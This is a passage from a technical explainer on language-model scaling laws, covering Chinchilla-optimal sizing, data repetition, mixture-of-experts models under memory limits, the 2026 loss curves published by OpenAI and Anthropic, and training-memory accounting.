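| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2×10²³ | 51 billion |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0×10²³ | 65 billion |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6×10²³ | 85 billion |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9×10²³ | 70 billion |

Under the Chinchilla scaling law, Microsoft and NVIDIA's MT-NLG was about six times too large for its compute, and GPT-3 was more than three times too large. Smaller models take less memory to train, because the memory for weights, gradients and optimizer state is proportional to the number of parameters, but they need more text to use the same compute. The best model for MT-NLG's compute would have needed about 1.7 trillion tokens, over six times as many as MT-NLG was trained on.

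DeepMind tested the prediction by training Chinchilla with roughly the same compute as its earlier model, Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best size for this budget was between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and they chose 70 billion. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0 percent. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, it averaged 65.1 percent against Gopher's 54.4 percent. It also had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, so it needed less memory and compute to generate each token.

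The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla used a different optimizer from Gopher (AdamW instead of Adam), a slightly different tokenizer and a different mixture of the same text sources. On a test set of Wikipedia articles, Chinchilla's perplexity was 7.16 and Gopher's was 7.75, a difference in loss of 0.08. The corrected formula predicts a difference of only about 0.03 on the training text. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that Chinchilla's training data, which was four times as large, might have included some of the test text. The change of optimizer also helped. Part of Chinchilla's advantage therefore probably came from something other than its size, but the law also predicts a lower loss for Chinchilla.

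In *Cerebras-GPT*, Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023) at the AI chip maker Cerebras tested the ratio on a public dataset called the Pile. They trained seven models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and compared them with Pythia, a family of public models each trained on 300 billion tokens of the same dataset. The further a Pythia model was above 20 tokens per parameter, the worse its loss was for its compute. The largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters and about 25 tokens per parameter, had a loss only 0.3 percent above the curve fitted to the Cerebras models. Dey and colleagues had also predicted the loss of their 13-billion-parameter model from the smaller ones, and the prediction was accurate to within 0.5 percent.

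A smaller model trained on more tokens can perform nearly as well as a larger one trained with similar compute. Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on about 107 tokens per parameter, and Cerebras's 6.7-billion-parameter model used almost the same compute at 20 tokens per parameter. The Cerebras model had a slightly lower loss, 1.704 compared with 1.720, but the models' average accuracies on seven question-answering and reasoning tasks were 51.2 and 51.3 percent.

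### Training for heavy use

The 20:1 rule counts only training compute, but a model also needs compute every time someone uses it. Generating or reading one token takes a forward pass, which costs 2 FLOP per parameter. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, combine the two costs in one budget F:

6 × N × D + 2 × N × D_inf = F

D_inf is the number of tokens the model will process over its lifetime after training. Minimizing the Chinchilla formula under this constraint gives

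α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β × (1 + D_inf/(3D))

When D_inf = 0, this reduces to the earlier condition. As expected use grows, the factor on the right grows, so the best model has a larger loss from limited size and a smaller loss from limited data, which means it is smaller and trains on more tokens.

Suppose the example run's budget of 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP also had to cover serving 60 trillion tokens. Serving that many tokens with a trillion-parameter model would take the entire budget. With the corrected constants, the best model has about 410 billion parameters and trains on about 29 trillion tokens, or 71 per parameter. Training takes about 60 percent of the budget and serving takes the rest.

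Many released models far exceed this ratio. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 1,900 per parameter. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) lists Llama 2 7B at 2 trillion tokens (roughly 290 per parameter), Gemma 7B at 6 trillion (860) and Gemma 2 9B at 8 trillion (890). It attributes the practice to smaller models needing less compute to answer each query. It also argues that training this way saves even more compute when developers have a model answer the same question several times.

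*Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) collected the sizes and token counts of 257 base models, which are models before any fine-tuning. Among dense models, the median number of training tokens per parameter was about 6,800 for models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for those with 1 to 10 billion, and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion.

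Training Llama 3 8B used about 7.2×10²³ FLOP. Under the 20:1 rule, that compute would have trained a 77-billion-parameter model on 1.5 trillion tokens. The corrected formula predicts a loss about 0.05 lower for the larger model, though Llama 3 8B's ratio of 1,900 tokens per parameter is well outside the range of the data used to fit the formula. In use, the larger model would also need about 1.4×10¹¹ more FLOP per token. After about 5 trillion tokens, this extra compute would equal the compute used for training. A small model also fits on cheaper hardware, an advantage that is not included in the formula.

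### When text runs short

The example run needs 20 trillion tokens, and good text is limited. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a web dataset whose filters keep only 2.4 percent of a 280-trillion-token crawl, or about 6.7 trillion tokens. The run would have to train on that dataset about three times.

Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over the same text are close to lossless for their models and data, as *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) recounts. More recent experiments measure the cost of repetition more closely. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 passes, at 5 to 300 tokens per parameter including repeats. They also trained each model size on different amounts of fresh text for a single pass. For each repeated run, they could then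 find how much fresh text would have given the same loss. If U is the number of unique tokens, D the total including repeats and U_eq the equivalent amount of fresh text, the average value of a repeated token is

η = (U_eq − U)/(D − U)

A value of 1 means that repeated tokens are as good as fresh ones. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. Tokens in later passes were worth less, especially for models with few tokens per parameter. After eight passes, the average value was zero or below at 5 tokens per parameter and about 0.65 at 300. The value fell to one half after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 passes, where D/N is the number of tokens per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is between five and six passes.

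Chai and Xiong then calculated the best split of compute between model size and training tokens for a fixed amount of text. The best ratio stays at 16 to 24 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, so a developer with limited text can at first keep using N = √(C/120), increasing the model size and the number of passes together as compute grows. This stops working at about five or six passes. With 500 million unique tokens, the predicted loss was lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, and within the range they studied, any further compute raised it.

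At that point there are about three unique tokens per parameter. If the same limit held at much larger scale, 6.7 trillion unique tokens would support a model of about 2 trillion parameters, so the example run would be within it. Repetition would still have a cost. In Chai and Xiong's fit, the extra loss compared with fresh text is

ΔL = 0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (R − 1) × N/U

and R is the number of passes. The loss here is in bits per byte of text. For three passes over 6.7 trillion tokens, z is about 0.3 and the extra loss is about 0.006. Assuming four bytes per token, this is about 0.015 in the units used elsewhere, or a quarter of the example run's excess loss. This is a very rough estimate, since it extrapolates from models thousands of times smaller.

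In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) are less optimistic about repeating data for large models. They replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number of tokens, in which each repeated token counts as a fraction of a fresh one. In models with 14 to 600 million parameters, the fitted fraction fell with model size and with the number of tokens per parameter. Extrapolating from this fit, they recommend four passes only for models of around 3 billion parameters trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and fewer for larger models. If the extrapolation holds, a trillion-parameter model would gain little from repeated passes over its training data.

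Chai and Xiong found the opposite trend, with repeated tokens worth more when there were more tokens per parameter. They attribute the disagreement to the method Qin and colleagues used, which inferred the value of a repeated token from a fitted formula. Where the loss curve is nearly flat, an error of a few thousandths in the loss changes the inferred value greatly. When Chai and Xiong used the same method on their own runs, the trend they had found disappeared. The formula also assumes that repetition never does harm, but about a quarter of their repeated runs that had a comparison ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. Chai and Xiong's direct measurements are the better evidence on this point. Neither team tested models near the size of current large models.

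Huang and colleagues trained larger models, with up to 778 million parameters. Their largest ordinary transformer, trained on 12.5 unique tokens per parameter outside the embedding table, had a loss of 2.205 after one pass over the data, 2.143 after two, 2.114 after three and 2.095 after four. Each additional pass lowered the loss, but by less than the one before.

When compute is plentiful, a developer can also spend it on a larger model. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 million unique tokens with no limit on compute. A model with 257 million parameters had a loss of 3.88 at the usual strength of weight decay, the part of AdamW that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Its loss was 3.42 with much stronger weight decay and the learning rate and number of passes tuned to match. A model with 1.4 billion parameters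 reached 3.347 with the stronger setting, although it had 14 parameters for every unique token.

This result limits what Chai and Xiong's experiment can show, because they used one training recipe throughout. The point at which more compute does harm probably depends on how well the recipe prevents the model from memorizing its text. Xu and colleagues also found that the penalty for having less text grows with model size, which the Chinchilla formula cannot capture. Scarce text and ample compute favor larger models, which need more memory. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, a model more than five times as large reduced the loss by 0.07.

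Loosening the filters is another option. Jha and colleagues compared one training pass over unfiltered web text with 32 passes over strictly filtered text. The unfiltered text gave a lower loss, though they expect moderate filtering with some repetition to beat both.

### Mixture-of-experts models

For a mixture-of-experts model, the compute constraint is 6 × N_act × D = C, where N_act is the number of active parameters. Adding experts reduces the part of the loss caused by limited model size and takes little extra compute, so the best split uses fewer active parameters and more training tokens than it would for a dense model with the same compute budget.

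Ludziejewski and colleagues fitted one formula to dense and mixture-of-experts models together, using over 280 runs with up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters:

L = a × Ê^δ × N_act^(α + γ ln Ê) + b × Ê^ω × D^(β + ζ ln Ê) + c

Ê is the number of experts, E, adjusted for the small benefit of the first few experts and the diminishing returns from very large numbers of them. The exponents α and β are negative. For any fixed number of experts, the formula reduces to the Chinchilla formula with constants specific to that number, so the earlier derivation applies. All the mixture-of-experts models in the study sent each token to one expert, and each expert was as large as the feed-forward block of a dense model.

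The formula gives these compute-optimal models:

| Compute (FLOP) | Experts | Active parameters | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1 (dense) | 1.7 billion | 9.7 billion | 5.7 |
| 10²⁰ | 8 | 990 million | 17 billion | 17 |
| 10²⁰ | 32 | 669 million | 24.9 billion | 37 |
| 10²² | 1 (dense) | 18.8 billion | 88.6 billion | 4.7 |
| 10²² | 8 | 14.4 billion | 115.8 billion | 8.0 |
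| 10²² | 32 | 12.2 billion | 136.9 billion | 11 |

At either budget, models with more experts have fewer active parameters, train on more tokens and reach a lower loss. The dense models have about 5 tokens per parameter, far below 20, so the best ratio also depends on the text and training recipe. Ludziejewski and colleagues used heavily filtered educational web pages.

Mixture-of-experts models use compute more efficiently but need more memory. By the paper's formula for counting parameters, the 32-expert model at 10²² FLOP has about 265 billion parameters in total, 14 times as many as the dense model. The usual view is therefore that they suit developers with plenty of memory and little compute.

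### The best model under a memory cap

Ludziejewski and colleagues tested that view by adding a cap M on total parameters:

minimize L subject to 6 × N_act × D = C and N_total ≤ M

If memory limits a dense model to fewer parameters than the compute-optimal number, the leftover compute has to go to extra training tokens, which help less and less. A mixture-of-experts model with the same total number of parameters uses fewer of them on each token, so it can train on more tokens with the same compute, but doing less computation per token hurts its performance. Which effect is larger depends on the compute budget and the memory limit.

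One experiment compared a dense model with mixture-of-experts models that had two and four experts, all with 1.1 billion total parameters. The dense model used all of its parameters for each token, the two-expert model used 709 million and the four-expert model used 426 million. In one matched set of runs, each using about 8×10¹⁹ FLOP, the dense model trained on 12 billion tokens, the two-expert model on about 19 billion and the four-expert model on 31 billion. Over a range of compute budgets, the mixture-of-experts models reached a lower loss than the dense model, even where the dense model trained past its compute-optimal number of tokens.

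The difference is small. The fitted formula predicts losses of about 2.62, 2.61 and 2.60 for those three runs. Its largest error on held-out runs was 0.018, about as large as the predicted gap between the dense and four-expert models, so the measured comparison is better evidence. The larger benefit comes after training, because the two-expert and four-expert models need 36 and 61 percent less compute per token than the dense model.

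In a further version, the cap also covers the key-value cache, which holds results from earlier tokens so that the model does not recompute them when it generates text. The cache grows with the model's width and number of layers:

N_total + 2 × T × layers × width ≤ M

T is the number of tokens in the cache. A mixture-of-experts model is narrower and has fewer layers than a dense model with the same total parameters, so its cache is smaller. The following table gives the best number of experts for three amounts of memory, with BF16 weights and about 16,000 tokens in the cache. The memory sizes correspond to a high-end consumer graphics card, one H100 and a machine with eight H100s.

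| Training compute (FLOP) | 24 GB | 80 GB | 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ | 1 (dense) | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 (dense) | 1 (dense) | 16 |

Dense models outperform mixture-of-experts models when memory is small relative to compute. Any model that fits in memory can then be trained on a very large number of tokens, so more tokens help little and the number of active parameters matters more. The best number of experts increases with more memory or less compute.

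Ludziejewski and colleagues also offer the rule of thumb that a model with E experts, up to eight, beats a compute-optimal dense model with the same total number of parameters if it trains on E times as many tokens. For example, a four-expert model with 1.1 billion parameters and 32 billion tokens beats a dense one with 1.1 billion parameters and 8 billion tokens. The four-expert model uses about 55 percent more training compute, so the rule alone does not show that it is more efficient, but the matched test does because it used equal compute.

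These results apply to the memory a model needs when people use it. The cap covers the weights and the cache but not gradients or optimizer state. At 2 bytes per parameter, 80 GB holds the weights of a 40-billion-parameter model. At the common 16 bytes per parameter for the full training state, it holds only 5 billion parameters. A developer whose limit is training memory can still use the method, but has to set M to account for the gradients and optimizer state.

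The small scale of the experiments is a bigger problem for anyone planning a large run. The largest runs in the paper's list used about 5×10²⁰ FLOP, so the bottom row of the table extrapolates by a factor of about 2,000. With the published constants, the formula's trend toward fewer active parameters reverses above about 5×10²³ FLOP. At the example run's budget, the formula gives a 32-expert model about 4.5 trillion active parameters and only one token per active parameter, which contradicts the paper's own findings at smaller scale. The formula is useful for comparing models at up to perhaps 10²³ FLOP, but not for sizing a frontier run.

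Abnar, Shah and colleagues at Apple (2025) studied the same question at about the same time in *Parameters vs FLOPs*. They define sparsity as the share of experts that are inactive for each token, S = (E − K)/E, where E is the total number of experts and K is the number active. A model that uses one of eight experts has S = 0.875. Under the definition used here, total parameters divided by active ones, the same model would have a sparsity of about 6 in Ludziejewski's design, rather than 8, because the attention blocks are always active.

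Abnar and colleagues found that, at a fixed compute budget with no limit on model size, the loss kept falling as sparsity S rose, while the best total number of parameters rose and the best number of active parameters fell. When the total was fixed, the loss was lowest at an intermediate S for models up to a certain size, and above that size more sparsity always lowered the loss. The best S rose with total parameters and fell with compute. This matches the pattern in Ludziejewski's table, which comes from different runs and a different formula. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fitted Abnar's formula to new runs and again found, at all five budgets it covered, that the best total number of parameters rose with sparsity and the best number of active parameters fell.

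*Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) compared how well total and active parameter counts predict performance. Total parameters alone explained 93 percent of the variation between models, and active parameters alone explained 64 percent. A developer who switches to a mixture of experts to save compute therefore still has a strong reason to give the model many total parameters, despite the memory they take.

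A lower loss does not always mean better performance on other tasks. Abnar and colleagues found that dense and sparse models with equal loss did about equally well on tests of language understanding and world knowledge, but sparser models did worse on reading comprehension. They suspect this is because sparser models do less arithmetic per token, though they did not confirm it.

Suppose the example run's trillion parameters belonged to a mixture-of-experts model with a sparsity of 21, like A.X K2. About 48 billion parameters would be active, and training on the same 20 trillion tokens would take 5.7×10²⁴ FLOP, a twenty-first of the dense run's compute. The training state would need as much memory as the dense run's. The run would have about 420 tokens per active parameter, which is not unusually high, since the median mixture-of-experts model in Huang's survey trained on 1,640.

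Training on so many tokens per active parameter makes a shortage of text more serious, and repeating text harms mixture-of-experts models more than dense ones. Jha and colleagues trained both kinds of model, with 80 million to 1 billion active parameters, on the same total number of tokens but varied how often the text repeated. Eight passes over the same text did little harm to the smallest dense models. The mixture-of-experts models began to perform worse at four passes and fell behind the dense models at 32, although they had been better on fresh text. The harm depended on total parameters, so it was greater for sparser models. Strong dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, let the mixture-of-experts models beat dense ones even after more than 64 passes, but no method fully matched training on fresh text.

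## Predicting what a larger run will gain

With a fitted law and a model size for each budget, a developer can also forecast the loss of a run that nobody has carried out. The forecast estimates how much extra compute will lower the loss, and developers use it to justify the expense. But customers pay for what a model can do, so developers have to judge how the loss relates to the model's abilities.

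### A forecast from the Chinchilla formula

At 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of 1.2×10²⁴ FLOP trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives its excess loss as

482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658 = 0.072 + 0.066 = 0.138

The table also includes a budget a hundred times smaller and the example run's budget, which is a hundred times larger. The accelerator counts are based on the example run's speed and 90-day length.

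| Compute (FLOP) | Accelerators | Parameters | Tokens | Excess loss | Total loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2×10²² | 4 | 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.314 | 2.131 | 8.4 |
| 1.2×10²⁴ | 386 | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.138 | 1.955 | 7.1 |
| 1.2×10²⁶ | 38,600 | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 0.061 | 1.878 | 6.5 |

The excess loss falls with compute C as C^−0.178, so a hundredfold increase divides it by about 2.3, a tenfold increase divides it by 1.5, and a doubling lowers it by about 12 percent. The total loss falls by a much smaller percentage because it includes a constant floor of 1.817. Going from 386 accelerators to 38,600 lowers the total by 0.077, or 4 percent. Doubling the example run's compute would lower it by another 0.007.

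These forecasts extrapolate far beyond the runs used to fit the formula. Hoffmann's unrounded original constants match the small runs nearly as well as the corrected ones, but they predict a loss of 1.795 for the example run instead of 1.878. That difference is about as large as the whole gain that the corrected fit predicts from the last hundredfold increase. The two fits differ less on the gain itself, which is 0.103 with the original constants and 0.077 with the corrected ones, and the gain is mainly what someone needs to choose between two budgets.

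A developer can make better predictions by fitting a scaling law to small runs of its own design on its own data. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, predicting the model's final loss on the company's own code from models trained with thousands of times less compute.

### Why a small drop in loss can be worth the money

The scaling law gives only the average loss, and a larger model does not improve on all tokens equally. Many tokens are easy to predict, such as the last word of a common phrase, and others are close to unpredictable, such as a stranger's name. Suppose that a model improves only on the 2 percent of tokens that take some reasoning to predict, and that the probability it gives the right token in those cases rises from 2 to 95 percent. The average loss falls by 0.02 × ln(0.95/0.02), or 0.077, which equals the gain from the last hundredfold increase in the table. The same 0.077 could come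 from a tiny improvement on every token, which users would hardly notice.

Small improvements in accuracy per step can produce large improvements on long tasks. If a task takes 100 steps and the model gets each one right 97 percent of the time, it completes the whole task about 5 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds 37 percent of the time. A test that scores only the final answer can therefore show almost no improvement for several model generations and then a sudden jump, even though the loss falls smoothly.

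Researchers call abilities that appear suddenly in larger models emergent. Smaller models turned out to have some of these abilities too, so *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by pretraining loss instead of size or compute. Models with the same loss performed about equally well whatever their size. On some tasks, scores stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell below a threshold. This supports using loss to predict ability, but a developer can locate a threshold only after some model has crossed it.

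The loss also matters because later training builds on the pretrained model. Scaling laws describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, writes that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and the later stages let the model use it.

### GPT-4.5 and the supposed plateau

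In 2024, press reports began to suggest that larger pretraining runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains. The reports often mentioned scaling laws, but they rarely made clear whether the larger models had a higher loss than the laws predicted or had reached the predicted loss without being much more useful.

The main evidence was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. According to tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, every model OpenAI released in the two years after GPT-4 was smaller than GPT-4, so GPT-4.5 was the first real increase in scale since 2023. OpenAI's launch video showed only small improvements over GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 also did worse than o3-mini, a model about 50 times cheaper that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. Within about six weeks of the release, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4.5.

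OpenAI's team did not think the law had failed. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on the team's remarks, quotes one member as saying that test loss is predictable and that lower test loss means greater intelligence. The team also described a convention in which each whole GPT number means about 100 times more compute. A half-number step would then mean about ten times more compute, which should divide the excess loss by about 1.5.

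### The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published

For years outsiders could not check any of this, because the large developers kept their losses secret. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining losses of 13 released models and one unreleased model in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). All were measured on code from OpenAI's own codebase that the company had kept out of training. According to the notes on GPT-4.5, OpenAI trusts this test because nobody outside has the code, so it cannot have leaked into the training data. The values below are most of those in the chart, taken from a table in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026).

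| Date | Model | Loss on OpenAI's code |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o, o1 | 0.904 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1, o3 | 0.902 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | 0.893 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 |
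| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 |
| November 2026 | Unreleased model | 0.732 |

The losses are far below the Chinchilla forecast of about 1.9, partly because code is more predictable than web text. The loss fell by only 0.020 in the nearly two and a half years from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but by 0.127 in the 11 months after GPT-5.2. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

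The models in the flat stretch were mostly not larger, so the stretch does not show that larger runs had stopped working. GPT-4.5, the exception, had a lower loss than every other OpenAI model until February 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the stages after pretraining.

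GPT-4.5 did gain less than the Chinchilla exponents predict, though. The unreleased model reached a loss of 0.732 on this code, so the floor must be lower than that, and GPT-4's excess loss was at least 0.181. Ten times the compute should have divided that excess by 1.5, lowering the loss by at least 0.061. The measured drop from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was 0.037, about 60 percent of that minimum. This is a crude test, because the tenfold increase in compute is inferred from a naming convention and the exponents come from experiments on web text. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures do not correct for this.

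Anthropic responded on December 4 with its own curve, which runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to models it had not yet released and also shows loss falling over time. The curve appears in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an essay by Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer. A Chinese news report on the essay, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), describes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than the others and a clearly higher ability score than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

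By the end of 2026, two leading developers had published curves on which pretraining was still improving, and OpenAI's pretraining was improving faster than before.

### How much of the drop came from compute

OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, so it does not show the relation between loss and compute that a scaling law describes. Raschka reads the chart as proof that pretraining has not hit a plateau, but he would have liked to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the 2026 models lie on the old scaling law or below it. They could lie below it because better algorithms and data lower the loss at a given compute, which shifts the whole curve down.

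Pachocki attributes most of the 2026 acceleration to long-term investments in research and compute, and only part of it to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the METR analysis, similarly argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved those problems around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and then use the compute that had built up. On this account, part of the steep drop is a one-time catch-up, and extending the line at 0.156 a year would be a mistake. The commenter calls this the null hypothesis to beat and does not claim certainty.

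Anthropic's figures also suggest that factors other than compute play a large role. According to 凤凰网, an Anthropic co-founder said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often far less. The example run would use more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

The unknown floor makes it harder still to convert a drop in loss into compute. If the excess loss falls as C^−0.178, the amount of compute equivalent to OpenAI's drop from 0.888 to 0.761 depends heavily on the floor:

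| Assumed floor | Excess loss before | Excess loss after | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.488 | 0.361 | 5 times |
| 0.6 | 0.288 | 0.161 | 26 times |
| 0.7 | 0.188 | 0.061 | 560 times |

Pachocki lists the unknown floor as one of the challenges of using loss as a measure. A developer can estimate the floor by fitting a scaling law to its own runs, but outsiders can't, because too few loss values are published and those come from models with different recipes.

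### Why the labs' numbers are not comparable

Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own text, so only the shapes of their loss curves can be compared.

The companies also split text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, according to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total penalty of 1,000. If one tokenizer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, the losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77. That difference is larger than OpenAI's entire improvement during 2026. Dividing the total penalty by the number of bytes in the passage instead removes the problem, provided that both models read the same passage.

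Even one company's curve can mislead if the models' training data changes. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of measuring on code, since recent models train on more of it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI itself says the held-out text is small. The best evidence comes from *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, in which Ivanov measured the loss of 19 models with public weights on web text, code and a third mixture. The losses on the three agreed closely, and the choice of text hardly changed the results. However, Ivanov did not test OpenAI's models or use OpenAI's code.

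### Ability that the loss does not measure

Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining and that later methods mostly harness it. Tests of ability go out of date. GPT-2 would score close to nothing on today's tests, and GPT-4 came close to full marks on those of GPT-3's time. The loss on a fixed body of text can track all of these models. Pachocki therefore proposes that developers use this loss, with other measurements, to set common limits on how far they advance their models before they can monitor them better.

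Kaplan agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. The first objection in the Anthropic essay is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. Some of the evidence uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score. These are the figures that oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the essay, gives for OpenAI's models:

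| Model | Pretraining loss | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same pretraining loss, but o1, which had much more reinforcement learning, scores 15.5 points higher. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 likewise had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The table also explains the reaction to GPT-4.5. Extra pretraining raised its score 10 points above GPT-4o's, which is about seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 16.6 points a year. But by then users were comparing it with o1 and o3-mini, which had gained more from reinforcement learning.

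The same thing happened across the industry. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration in the best ECI score to April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat, and notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

To estimate how much models improve for reasons other than lower loss, Ivanov fitted ECI as a linear function of loss and release date, using models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best score among models with public weights rose by 13.3. About half of the improvement (95 percent interval: 35 to 75 percent) therefore came from something other than lower loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this share is the same for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It would probably rise if developers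 limited pretraining and put their effort into later stages. Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on loss would push them to do so.

The relation broke down in the other direction in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall seven times as fast but ECI growth did not speed up to match. METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use extra output, so a fixed test setup may understate some models' gains. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its usual reports.

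Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can change the loss without changing what the model can do, through the training setup or the format of the test text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme case in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to any token containing it, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. This matters mostly when developers have a reason to report a high loss, as they would under a limit but not when using loss privately to choose their next run.

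Loss can still be a sign that abilities are about to change, though it doesn't show which ones. OpenAI tests its models on unsolved mathematics problems, and Pachocki writes that breakthroughs began to come one after another once the company switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. GPT-6 Astra, released two months before GPT-6.2 Astra, had a loss only about 0.02 higher. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Under the Chinchilla exponents, reducing the loss from 0.732 to 0.70 would take about 1.8 times as much compute if the floor is 0.4 and nearly 5 times as much if it is 0.6. Pachocki does not know what those capabilities will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them yet.

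## Counting the memory a run needs

After choosing a model size, a developer has to check that a training step fits in memory. Each replica needs memory for the training state, which depends on the number of parameters, and for activations, which depend on how much text the replica processes at once. Some memory also goes to temporary buffers and to gaps that the program cannot use. The developer can estimate the training state and activations on paper but has to leave a margin for the rest.

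### Training state

The standard count comes from *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), a Microsoft paper about reducing training memory. The count is for training with the Adam optimizer and mixed precision, the usual combination of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers.

| Item | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|
| Working weights (16-bit) | 2 |
| Gradients (16-bit) | 2 |
| Full-precision weights (32-bit) | 4 |
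| Adam's average of the gradient (32-bit) | 4 |
| Adam's average of the squared gradient (32-bit) | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

OpenAI's GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters. Its 16-bit weights take 3 GB, but its training state takes 24 GB, or 16 bytes per parameter. At the same rate, the example run needs 16 TB, of which 12 TB is optimizer state. That would fill 200 accelerators before they processed any text.

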